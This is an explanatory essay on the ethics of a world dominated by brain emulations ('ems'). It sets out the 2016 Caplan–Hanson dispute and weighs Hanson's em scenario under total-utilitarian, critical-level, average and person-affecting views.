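# Would a world of uploaded minds be a catastrophe? Total-utilitarian, person-affecting and humanist answers

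## The emulation scenario and the dispute over its value

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. A mind that runs as one is called an upload or an em, and uploading is the process of making an em from a person. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but some writers on the long-term future have worked out in detail what might follow if people could do it cheaply. The best-known scenario is an em world, in which ems do most of the work and make up most of the population. Most ems earn very little, and biological humans live on the margins. People who accept that description still disagree about whether it would be a triumph or a catastrophe.

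Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, two economists at George Mason University, had this disagreement in public in June 2016, the month Hanson's book on the em world came out. On June 13, on the Econlib blog EconLog (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate three scenarios on a scale from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it currently exists, the em world as the book describes it, and that world if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year.

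Hanson answered the same day, after protesting that he had written the book as an expert on facts and that his values should be irrelevant. He also changed the questions. One was about extinction, and he took this to mean that Caplan wanted the value of the entire future, so he rated whole futures from 0 for the worst case to 10 for the best.

| Caplan's question | The future Hanson rated | Rating |
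|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| The em world as the book describes it | Civilization reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| An em world with human extinction within a year | The same, except that biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

The 5 reflects more than em life, because some of the gap between 2 and 5 comes from what might follow the em stage. Hanson did not say how much.

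Caplan replied in a second Econlib post that this was what he had expected and feared. He was not even slightly worried that robots would wipe out mankind. But if they did, he wrote, it would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and no number of ems, however large, could make up for it. (He had a reason for asking about a single year. Ems run fast, so many generations of them would live and work within it, and he argued in another Econlib post that each generation would have its own chance to expropriate humanity.)

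Hanson objected in the comments that nobody could fairly accuse him of indifference. If the future as a whole has enormous value, he said, then a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance between the worst future and the best is worth 10^15 good lives. A tenth of a point is one-hundredth of that distance, or 10^13 good lives, which is more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. So Hanson can consistently hold that the extinction of biological humans would be a greater harm than any in history. But on his own numbers, he cannot treat it as a decisive objection. Reaching the em stage adds three points and losing biological humans subtracts a tenth of a point, which leaves an em world without humans 2.9 points above a human world without AI. Caplan had accused him of treating extinction as a minor drawback of progress, and on these numbers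 it is minor relative to the gain.

Hanson also said, more sharply, that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think a creature must be made of the right sort of atoms to be conscious or to matter morally. Hanson recalls in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan's main concern about an early draft was that it said too little about humans, because Caplan does not think robots can be conscious. The two men disagreed about a fact as well as a value, and the ratings alone do not show which disagreement mattered more.

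### How an em world would come about

The scenario is much older than the book. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposed that scientists learn how small units of the brain (such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells) behave while they still understand little about how the whole brain works. They then take apart one brain, record each unit, its internal state and its connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to inputs much as the original brain did. Hanson compared this to porting software, where a programmer who understands a program's language can move it to a new machine without understanding the program itself.

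In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson said that emulation would first require cheap, fast parallel computers, scanners that capture an individual brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each type of brain cell takes signals in, changes state and sends signals out. None of these is ready, but he thought that all of them plausibly could be within about a century. In his scenario, nobody understands the brain's overall design, so nobody can do much to redesign it. An operator can start, stop, copy or erase an em, change its speed and make a limited set of tweaks, but cannot splice one person's musical talent into another. Ems are therefore psychologically human, though far from a random sample of humans.

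Most of what is strange about the scenario comes from copying. In Hanson's 1994 example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who is already an em. The copy would have her memories and skills but would start out without her possessions, spouse or job. Hanson supposes that she is indifferent to whether more people like her exist, and that she will agree if the copy would find its life worth living. In practice, this depends on whether the copy could earn enough for some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy had to borrow the price of its own brain and body, provided that its wages would cover the repayments too. As long as pay stays above her minimum, she has the same reason to agree to more copies.

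Even if most em lawyers refused such offers, the few who accepted would be enough to push the wage for contract law down to roughly the lowest that any one capable em lawyer would take. Many other lawyers would then lose their jobs even as the number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the profession could be copies of one woman.

How far would wages fall? They stop falling when capable ems no longer think copies worth making at the going rate, or else when ems cannot cover the cost of their own upkeep. Very few people today would accept a job that paid only for bare upkeep, so one might expect human preferences to halt the decline early. Hanson's answer is that the preferences would not stay put. Copying multiplies the people who are able, who will work for little and who value life even when it is hard or short, and a copy inherits its original's values far more reliably than a child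 inherits a parent's. Lenders would hurry the process along by seeking out exactly these people, who are the most likely to repay. Before long the workforce would descend from a handful of people with the most extreme preferences. (Hanson did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. He expected them to give up any consumption that does not pay for itself in long-run productivity.)

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that once about 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful mental tweaks exist, almost all wages will fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. He expects most pay to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, who would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). Economists would call these subsistence wages, but ems could mostly avoid the miseries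 that the term suggests. They need not go hungry or fall ill, and their virtual surroundings can be beautiful at almost no cost. Leisure is expensive, however, because every hour of it uses hardware that someone has to pay for.

All of this assumes competition and light regulation. Hanson grants that strong global coordination to restrict copying could prevent it, but he thinks the required surveillance would be hard to manage.

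### Short lives, fast minds and a very short era

An em needs rest, but a fresh copy of a rested em can work for a while without any. Hanson therefore expects most work to fall to what he calls spurs, copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many spur tasks would last about an hour. Using spurs would cut labor costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever they learned on the job would be lost. In his talk he described an em plumber who remembers twenty years of working two hours a day. On each of those days, a thousand copies of the plumber each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, though more than 99% of the plumber's time, summed over all the copies, went into work.

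Hanson sets aside the question of whether a spur dies at the end of its task. He predicts that ems will think of the ending as forgetting, like taking a drug at a party and remembering nothing the next day, because this attitude helps them get along in a competitive world. He says outright that the attitude need not be philosophically correct.

Ems can also run at different speeds. The cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed, over a range that extends at least a millionfold above and below human speed. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical. An em at that speed experiences about two years and nine months in one calendar day. After a few subjective centuries, its mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and it retires. The cheapest way to retire is to slow down. The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) gives an example in *Book Review*. If a year at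 normal speed costs $100, an em with $10 in savings can run at a thousandth of that speed for 10 cents a year, which a 1% return on its savings covers indefinitely. It then experiences about a week every twenty years, while the civilization around it advances rapidly and may well collapse.

Factories today can make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, and people take decades to raise and train. This limit on growth disappears once a factory can produce a skilled worker as fast as it produces anything else. Alexander quotes an estimate from the book that existing machine shops could reproduce their own mass of equipment in roughly one to three months. Hanson thinks that with further innovation the economy might double every "year, month, week, or day". His usual figure is a few weeks to a month. If output doubled every month, it would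 grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17-million-fold in two. The number of ems could grow along with output, and on Alexander's reading it would reach trillions within a few years of the first em. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes clans of copies that might each have billions or even trillions of members.

Hanson also has a historical argument for these rates. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people foraged, about every thousand years when they farmed, and about every 15 years since industry took over. Each era was shorter than the last but had a similar number of doublings. If the pattern continues, the economy will double in less than a month in the next era, which will last only a year or two. The evidence is thin, with only three eras and two transitions between them. Caplan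 gave monthly doubling a "near-zero prior probability". Hanson's own confidence is modest. According to Alexander, he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% overall.

The whole em era would thus fit into one or two calendar years, or one to two thousand years of experience for a typical em. Biological humans would all have to retire at once, though many would be rich if they had owned capital beforehand. Hanson says almost nothing about what would follow the em era, and he declines to recommend any of the scenario. In the talk he says he is describing what could happen in a world where no one is in charge, and that his audience does not have to like it.

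### How far brain emulation has come

Research is nowhere near this point. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that no method had yet recorded a whole brain of any species at the level of single neurons and single spikes, and that the largest piece of human brain whose individual connections had been mapped was about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simplified model of a fly's brain steering a virtual body, but the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, according to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the largest wiring map of a whole brain so far, which an international team published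 in September 2026. It covers a male fruit fly's 166,700 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

Behaving like the original is also weaker evidence of a successful copy than it may seem. Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like its target because it reproduces the same internal causes, and call one that only matches the outputs a simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer very well and still invent a childhood memory when asked for one. A similar doubt applies to the virtual fly. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that researchers at the University of Washington trained a virtual fly body to walk under the control of a worm's brain map, so realistic walking is weak evidence that anyone has copied a fly.

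Hanson's forecast also assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI, and that AI would be less than halfway to human abilities at that point, because otherwise there would be little demand for em labor. Experienced AI researchers had told him that their fields had covered 5 to 10% of the distance in twenty years, so he inferred that the rest would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced far faster than that, while emulation researchers are still working on the fly brain, so the order he assumed now looks wrong.

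The ethical question does not depend on whether the forecast is right. Caplan thought robots so unlikely to wipe out mankind that he did not worry about it, but he still had a firm opinion of how bad it would be. Similarly, someone sure that ems will never exist can ask whether trillions of poor, hardworking and mostly willing minds would make up for the eclipse of biological humanity. Their answer will depend on what they think makes an outcome good. The forecast matters for deciding how much effort to spend on bringing about or preventing such a world.

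### Welfare and three ways to judge

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the one living it. A life is worth living if its overall welfare is positive. At zero, living is neither good nor bad for the person. If welfare could be measured, a life with 60 units of good and 50 of bad would come out at +10, which makes it worth living but far from comfortable. With 70 units of bad, it would come out at −10, and the person would have been better off without it.

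Low wages do not settle which side of this line ems would fall on. Hanson writes that being an em seems good to most ems. Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a short assessment of the book, that em lives would be "hard, if not hellish" if ems were conscious at all. When Hanson's lawyer decides whether to copy herself, she asks whether the copy would *consider* its life worth living, better to have existed than not. But a person can be wrong about whether her own life is worth living, and the em economy selects for people who hold this opinion under harsh conditions, whether or not it is true of them.

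The verdicts on the em world mostly come from three ethical views. Total utilitarianism, or the total view, holds that an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who has it. A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter because of how they affect particular people, usually those who already exist, and that adding happy people is not in itself an improvement. A humanist view, as this report uses the term, is any view that humanity, or the goods of a human way of life, matter beyond the amount of welfare.

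Hanson's ratings fit the total view best, since he sums value over the whole future and gives humans no special weight for being biological. Caplan is harder to place, because people with any of the three views could agree with him that no number of ems would mitigate human extinction. A person-affecting thinker could agree because the new minds do nothing for the people who died, and a humanist could agree because extra welfare does not make up for the loss of humanity. A total utilitarian who shares Caplan's doubt that ems are conscious could also agree, because minds that feel nothing have no welfare to add.

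## The total-utilitarian view: adding up every life

The total view scores an outcome with a single sum:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here n is the number of individuals who ever live in that outcome, and each w is one individual's welfare over a whole life. The outcome with the higher V is better. For the sum to mean anything, welfare needs a real zero point and must be comparable between individuals, so that one life can contain twice as much of it as another. Thornley's *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* states both assumptions and gives a small example. One life at welfare 5 totals 5, and three lives at welfare 2 total 6, so the three lives are better. The sum is the same whether or not those three people already exist, and whether they run on neurons or chips.

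### Why count everyone?

Much of the view's appeal comes from its impartiality. Most people agree that someone's welfare matters no less if she lives far away or in another century. The total view extends this impartiality to people who will exist only if somebody creates them.

In *Debating myself*, a dialogue by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, one speaker argues that ignoring people who don't exist yet amounts to deciding that over 99.999% of one's fellow humans are not worth worrying about. The other asks whether it makes sense to consult the wishes of people who may never exist. People today can harm someone who will be born in 2300, but someone who is never born cannot miss anything. So counting future people equally does not establish that we should also count people who might never exist. For that, the total utilitarian needs the further claim that adding a good life makes the world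 better.

The best support for that claim may be what people already think about extinction. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity survives. The difference is that others will live after them. One explanation of why extinction is so much worse is that it prevents all the flourishing lives that would have followed. If so, it is not obvious why those lives have to be human.

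Total utilitarians also want to treat minds impartially, whether they run on brains or computers. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss the principle that two minds have the same moral status if they work in the same way and have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. The principle does not imply that ems are conscious, so Caplan could accept it and still think that ems do not matter.

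Critics also object to adding up gains and losses across different people. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* starts with the example of going to the dentist, which is sensible because a little pain now prevents more pain later. Utilitarians make the same trade between different people's lives. Critics reply that the person who suffers at the dentist is also the one who benefits, whereas a human who loses out to a crowd of ems gets nothing back.

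### How many lives there could be

If every life counts, a great deal depends on how many there could be. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made a rough estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer drawing on one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. This gives:

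10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second ÷ 10^17 operations per second per brain = 10^38 brains running at once

If a life lasts about a century, that is 10^38 lives per century. Bostrom also made a more cautious estimate without computer minds. If each star could support 10^10 biological humans, slightly more than Earth does now, 10^23 could live at one time.

The emulated population is 10^15 times larger. Bostrom's inputs are guesses, and the figure for each star assumes nanotechnology that does not exist, but the gap is so wide that large errors hardly matter. If emulating a brain took a million times more computing than he assumed, computers could still host a billion times as many people as planets could. The same is true if an emulated life were worth only a millionth as much as a biological one. So on the total view, nearly all the potential value of the future is in minds that run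 on computers, as long as those minds can have good lives. (The multiplication works for bad lives too. If the typical life were even slightly worse than nothing, 10^38 of them would be far worse than anything in history.)

Bostrom calls it a weak assumption that these lives would be worth living. People commonly think most lives today are, and a civilization able to colonize a supercluster could presumably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not do so. In Hanson's scenario, nobody is in charge and competition determines the conditions.

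Bostrom thinks the argument also applies to some non-utilitarians. Someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure should reach a similar conclusion, as long as they don't count one person's good life for less because many others have one, and don't heavily discount the future.

Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in colonizing space loses about 10^29 potential lives, but he argues that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. He calls a risk existential if it threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while a failure to colonize loses nearly all of them. He says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that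 rate, reaching the stars 1,000 years sooner would justify adding at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

A total utilitarian therefore has little reason to favor the em economy for its rapid growth. The ems of Hanson's era also count for little directly, because a few trillion of them over a year or two are negligible compared with 10^38 lives per century. It matters far more whether an em civilization would be more likely than a human one to survive and spread, and what kinds of minds it would spread.

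### Is Hanson a total utilitarian?

Hanson has similar concerns. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he grants that there are issues about the quality of the life that might fill the universe, but he worries mostly about whether life will fill it at all. He estimates that humans have multiplied their abilities about ten-million-fold so far, and that filling the universe would take another three to ten increases of that size. He fears that rich societies will settle for comfort and stop growing before then.

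In an online discussion, someone pressed Hanson to compare the em world with life now. He answered that billions of humans would still exist, about as well off as before, and that trillions of ems whose lives were worth living would join them. "That sounds good to me," he said. A total utilitarian would agree, and so might plenty of other people, because nobody in this comparison loses anything. For the same reason, his answer doesn't show whether he would trade humans for ems.

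Hanson's rating of 4.9 for an em world in which humans die out is a better test, and it fits the total view less neatly than it first appears. On Bostrom's numbers, biological humans could never make up more than about one part in 10^15 of the possible population. On the total view, their extinction alone should therefore lower the rating by far less than a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Hanson may give humans extra weight, or he may think their extinction would make the rest of the future go worse.

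Hanson describes his method in terms of economic efficiency rather than adding up welfare, and he defends that standard in *On Liberty vs. Efficiency*, another Overcoming Bias post. The economist estimates how much each person would pay for a change, or how much compensation they would need to put up with it, and recommends the change if the dollar amounts sum to more than zero. Hanson sees this as the work of a neutral adviser who helps people in conflict find deals, and he says it is not his place to tell them what to want.

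Adding dollars and adding welfare can give different answers. Suppose a policy would greatly improve the lives of a thousand poor ems, each of whom can afford to pay only $10 for it, but one rich human would have to be paid $50,000 to accept it. Total welfare might well rise, but the dollar total would be negative $40,000.

Hanson also states, in *Efficient Isn't Moral* on Overcoming Bias, that efficiency is not morality. He wants deal-making to take in the wants of robots, animals and future people who may never exist, so its scope is as wide as the total view's. Hanson calls this outlook "dealism", and Caplan dismissed it as absurd in a 2015 post on Econlib. Hanson is not a total utilitarian, though he reaches many of the same verdicts.

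### Super-beneficiaries

Bostrom's 10^38 lives are lives like ours, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could do much better. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources, and they list nine ways digital minds could qualify.

Copying lets a population of digital minds grow until it runs out of hardware. Even if each mind is only moderately happy, their total welfare could be enormous. Digital minds would probably also need few resources to run. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that sustains a human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one.

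Running minds faster is another way to create more experience, since a fast mind could fit thousands of subjective years into a calendar year. But total utilitarians have little reason to prefer this to running more minds, because running one mind a thousand times faster takes about as much computing power as running a thousand minds at normal speed and yields about as much experience. Speed matters more on views that favor existing individuals, who could use it to get far more life for themselves.

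Engineers could also build minds without the limits that evolution placed on human happiness. Evolution shaped human feelings to promote reproduction, and happiness was at best a by-product. Hunger limits how much people enjoy food, and boredom dulls almost any pleasure. Evolution may also have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments but cannot gain anything comparable from one meal.

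Ems would be easy to copy, cheap to run and fast, but they would mostly miss out on the redesigned pleasures. Nobody in Hanson's scenario could redesign them much, so they would still feel human boredom and pain. The human brain is also unlikely to be the most efficient source of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom note that much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else.

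So a total utilitarian would probably not choose to use that much computing power for an em world. If em lives are good, the em world is better than a world with only humans, but it could be much worse than a world of minds designed to flourish. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on many views that value new good lives, failing to create super-beneficiaries would be an existential catastrophe. By that standard, an em economy that lasted forever and crowded out anything better could also be a catastrophe, even if every em were glad to be alive.

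### The utility monster and the end of humanity

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought beings like these were an embarrassment for utilitarianism. In 1974 he imagined utility monsters, who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximizing total welfare would require sacrificing everyone else to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human life, but he accepted that a large enough population could produce a similar result. For example, a trillion ems who each gain a little can outweigh a few billion humans who lose everything.

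In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan argue that combining maximizing with the "multiple occupancy" theory of identity creates a new version of Nozick's utility monster. On this theory, a person who will later split in two was two people sharing one body all along. Someone whose em will one day make a thousand copies could therefore count as a thousand people today, and each of her pleasures would count a thousand times.

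Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism implies that humans should transfer all their resources to them and "let humanity perish" if humans are no longer useful. This assumes that everyone complies with the theory. Keeping anyone alive for another month would mean giving up 120 months of digital life. This goes well beyond Hanson's 4.9. Hanson treated human extinction as a loss that a good enough future could outweigh, whereas here it is the recommended policy.

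One reply is that humans already behave like utility monsters. *Humans are utility monsters* points out that nobody planning a hydroelectric dam adds up the losses to the squirrels in the valley, and that most people would refuse to wipe out humanity to save any number of nematodes. If their reason is that humans are more intelligent and have richer emotional lives, a mind with more of both could use the same reasoning against them. This reply is strong against anyone who defends human priority on those grounds, but much weaker against someone who is simply loyal to humanity, or who thinks it wrong to kill one person to benefit others.

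A total utilitarian about value can also reject the policy, because the formula only ranks outcomes. A duty to always bring about the best one requires a separate principle. Shulman and Bostrom mention that under deontological theories, which set rules for how to treat people regardless of the total, people often may choose whether to give away their own possessions and may not redistribute other people's. Such rules would protect humans from having their resources taken, but they would not change the judgment that the world would be better without humans, and that judgment is much of what Caplan finds horrifying.

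A total utilitarian can also reply, on practical grounds, that letting humans keep 0.01% of all resources would lower the total by only about 0.01%. Taking that share by force would be a mistake if it added even one chance in ten thousand of losing everything. This is a good reason to leave humans alone, but it depends on their share being small and would disappear if taking it became safe.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

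Parfit's objection to the total view applies even without superior minds. The view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber et al., 2021) repeats Parfit's original wording of this conclusion.

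Suppose the ten billion people have 100 units of welfare each, for a total of one trillion. Two trillion people with one unit each would have twice as much in total. For most of this debate's history, populations like the second existed only in thought experiments, but an em economy might produce one of that size within a few years.

However, a life on a subsistence wage need not be barely worth living. Bayesian Investor Blog's *Turning the Repugnant Conclusion into Utopia* (2009), a response to Hanson's posts, proposes designing software minds that are very happy with however little computing they get. It argues that the really repugnant thing is the cruelty of evolution, which makes creatures suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use. This proposal works better for newly designed minds than for ems, which inherit human needs. But ems would not go hungry or fall ill,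 so poverty should hurt them less than it hurts people now.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives four lines of argument for it and says that the opposition rests on a bare intuition that several distorting factors may have influenced. The 2021 paper has 29 authors, who disagree about the conclusion. Some of them think it is true, and others think it would be one consideration among many.

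It also matters what a life barely worth living is like. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, looked at survey evidence and concluded that, if the method is right, about 10% of people today have lives with negative welfare, which would put the zero point near the tenth percentile. He was not fully convinced, because a replication in India gave similar numbers, and one would expect life at the tenth percentile to be very different there than in America. But on this estimate, a life barely worth living is a fairly ordinary hard life, of a kind that hundreds of millions of people know. That makes Parfit's larger population easier to picture, but not necessarily more acceptable, since nobody in it would ever have anything better.

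### Other ways to do the sum

Anyone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion can change the formula without giving special weight to humans or to people who already exist. Their verdict on the em world then depends heavily on which change they make.

Hanson's comparison is a useful test case. Suppose there are ten billion humans, each with a welfare of 50 (80 units of good minus 30 of bad). Ten trillion ems are then added, each with a welfare of 10 (60 units of good minus 50 of bad), and the humans' lives stay the same.

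| Formula | Humans only | Humans and ems | Effect of adding the ems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.5 trillion | 100.5 trillion | Much better |
| Average welfare | 50 | About 10 | Much worse |
| Total after subtracting a critical level of 20 from each life | 0.3 trillion | −99.7 trillion | Much worse |
| Total with suffering counted double | 0.2 trillion | −399.8 trillion | Much worse |

Every em in this example has a life worth living by the ordinary sum, and no human loses anything. The em world still scores far lower on three of the four formulas.

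The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, since adding people with barely good lives lowers the average. But it makes the value of a new life depend on everyone else's welfare, including that of the dead. As Thornley explains, we might need to research how numerous and well-off the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to create anyone, and many philosophers reject the view for this reason. The view can also count adding a miserable life as an improvement, because a life at −5 raises an average of −10.

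A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from the value of each life before adding. With a level of 20, each em in the example counts as −10. With a level of 5, each would count as +5 and the verdict would reverse, so the verdict depends on a number that is hard to justify independently. The view also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. At a level of 20, creating one person with an awful life of −50 lowers the total by 70, while creating ten people with lives of +10 lowers it by 100, so on this view creating the awful life is better. Some philosophers instead use a range of levels and call one outcome better only if its total is at least as high at every level in the range and higher at some. With a range from 0 to 20, the em world would be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the human one.

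Copying causes further trouble, because the deduction applies once per life and someone has to decide when a new life begins. If an em makes a thousand one-day spurs, has it started a thousand new lives or continued one? Thornley argues that critical-level views go wrong either way. If each split brings a deduction, a pleasant life that keeps branching can come out worse than any number of awful lives. If splits bring no deduction, then enough barely worthwhile branches are better than any population of wonderful lives, and the Repugnant Conclusion is back. The total view gives the same sum however one divides the experiences into lives, and Thornley concludes that people should move toward it. The argument is especially relevant to the em world, where splitting would be part of an ordinary workday. (The average view has a related problem, since it has to divide by the number of lives.)

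Giving suffering extra weight also changes the verdict. Counting it double is arbitrary, but in the example any weight above 1.2 makes each em's life a net loss. Magnus Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, goes further and questions whether enough happiness can always outweigh a given amount of suffering. If extreme suffering has priority over everything else, trillions of contented ems cannot make up for it. The verdict then depends mainly on how many ems would suffer extremely, and that number could be large because copying a victim would cost no more than copying a worker.

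An empty universe contains no suffering, which is a problem for views that give absolute priority to preventing extreme suffering. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Would the End of the World really be so Bad?* grants that the end of sentient life would be very bad for most of those alive at the time, and asks whether it would also be bad in some broader sense. Someone who holds such a view may have to say no, even if almost everyone who would otherwise have lived in the future would have been happy.

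## The person-affecting view: what happens to people already alive

The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea behind person-affecting views in a slogan: we are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On this view, if a couple decide not to have a child who would have had a good life, nobody has lost anything. The same goes for ems that nobody creates, so the happiness of future ems is no reason to create them, however many there might be. The case for an em world then rests mainly on what it does for people who are already alive.

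### Whose welfare counts

The simplest version of the view counts only people who exist now. When a government decides whether to allow em copying, the welfare of the future copies doesn't count either way, even if they would be tortured, which is hard to accept. The view also favors humans only until ems exist, because ems count as present people as soon as someone creates them. If ten trillion ems then live alongside ten billion humans, the ems together get a thousand times as much weight as the humans.

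Another version counts only people who will exist whatever we decide. In principle this includes people in the distant future, but in practice it excludes nearly all of them. Bostrom explains why in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste*. Any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilize which eggs, so two policies lead to two different sets of people, and nobody in either set would have been better off under the other policy. Ems are a partial exception, because once someone has saved a scan, a company could run the same mind under a strict labor law or a lax one. If the em would exist under either law, lawmakers choosing between them would have to consider its welfare. But the welfare of ems who would exist only if an em economy went ahead is still no reason to start one.

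Views like these have trouble with an example from Parfit. A 14-year-old girl decides to have a child, who has a hard life but one worth living. If she had waited until she was 21, she would have had a different child with a much better life. It seems clear that she should have waited, yet the child she did have cannot complain, because if she had waited, that child would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

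Defenders of wide person-affecting views respond by comparing different possible people almost as if they were the same person. The philosopher Christopher Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, pairs as many people as he can in one outcome with people in another. The child a mother has now is paired with the child she would have had later, so having a child now leaves "her child" worse off than if she had waited. Similarly, suppose a company could staff its offices with copies of a miserable workaholic or copies of someone who enjoys the job. On a wide view, the company does something worse if it picks the workaholic, even though the two sets of copies are different minds.

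Most people who like Narveson's slogan do not want to be neutral about miserable lives. They think it is bad to create someone whose life is not worth living, though nobody is obliged to create someone whose life is. This combination is known as the asymmetry. Meacham gets it from a rule that he calls the Harm Minimizing View:

1. For each person, find the highest welfare they have in any available outcome, counting an outcome in which they don't exist as zero.
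2. For each outcome, add up how far the people in it fall below their own highest level. This sum is the harm done by choosing that outcome.
3. Choose an outcome with the least harm.

Suppose someone can create two people, one with welfare of +5 and the other −5, or create nobody. The happy person is at her highest level, so she adds no harm. The unhappy person would have been at zero if he had never existed, so he adds 5 units of harm. Creating nobody does no harm, because nobody exists to fall short of their highest level. The rule therefore favors creating nobody, whereas a total utilitarian would be indifferent.

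The difference is much larger with an em population. Take the ten billion humans from the earlier example, each with lifetime welfare of 50, and add ten trillion ems, this time with 99% at +10 and 1% at −10. On the total view, the ems add 98 trillion units of welfare. On Meacham's rule, the happy ems add nothing, and the 100 billion unhappy ones count as a trillion units of harm. Staying out of the em world would do as much harm only if it left the humans worse off by an average of 100 units each. So the rule permits this em world only if it raises average human lifetime welfare from 50 to at least 150.

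Leaving aside any effect on people alive today, the views compare as follows.

| View | Adding happy ems | Adding miserable ems | Creating ems with good lives instead of different ems with better ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| Only people who will exist either way count | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| The asymmetry, without pairing | Neutral | Bad | Neutral |
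| Meacham's view | Neutral | Bad | Bad |
| Total view | Good | Bad | Bad |

### What eight billion people would gain or lose

Under all of the person-affecting views, happy ems don't make an em world better, so the case for it depends on what happens to the eight billion people alive now. Nearly all of them would lose their wages. Hanson argued in 1994 that they could still end up richer, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. Ems would spend a large part of their wages repaying the loans for their brains and bodies. If most humans held a typical mix of assets, including shares in the firms that made these loans, their investment income would more than replace their lost wages, and they could keep getting richer without working.

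But people would have to own something beforehand to benefit, and billions own little besides their ability to work. If returns on investment kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, savings of $1,000 would grow to roughly $4 million in a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, and would no longer earn a wage.

Hanson suggested that people could prepare by selling fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds. He expected that many wouldn't, and that they would later demand that politicians fix their mistake. In that case, he preferred taxing ems and their copies to banning them. Wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax but still faster than without ems, so there would be enough to compensate everyone who lost out. He admitted that governments have often failed to find such deals. This one would be especially hard, since many of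 the losers would live in countries with no ems to tax. The money would also have to reach them within months. (In a footnote, Hanson points out that if one counts each copy separately, this would be a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich.)

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a bleaker possibility, in which most biological humans are "idle rentiers" who scrape by on savings or state subsidies. They may not be able to afford the anti-aging medicine and many other marvels of their time. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, replied in *Superintelligence 18* that this didn't seem especially likely. She thought humans would do quite well as long as they had some capital, kept most of it from being stolen or cleverly maneuvered away, and did not multiply too much.

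Population growth is the least worrying of these conditions for people alive today, because humans take decades to grow up and Hanson's em era lasts a year or two. Bostrom was describing a Malthusian world, where population has grown until most people live near subsistence, and many of its poor humans might not have been born yet. On the narrower person-affecting views, the poverty of people not yet born gives us little reason to avoid that world. The greater worry is for people who own nothing when their wages disappear.

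In the comments under Grace's post, Hanson challenged a reader who hoped for universal abundance. He said that only strict limits on population growth could deliver it, so it would mean abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't exist yet. A person-affecting thinker would reject the claim about poverty, because someone who is never created isn't poor.

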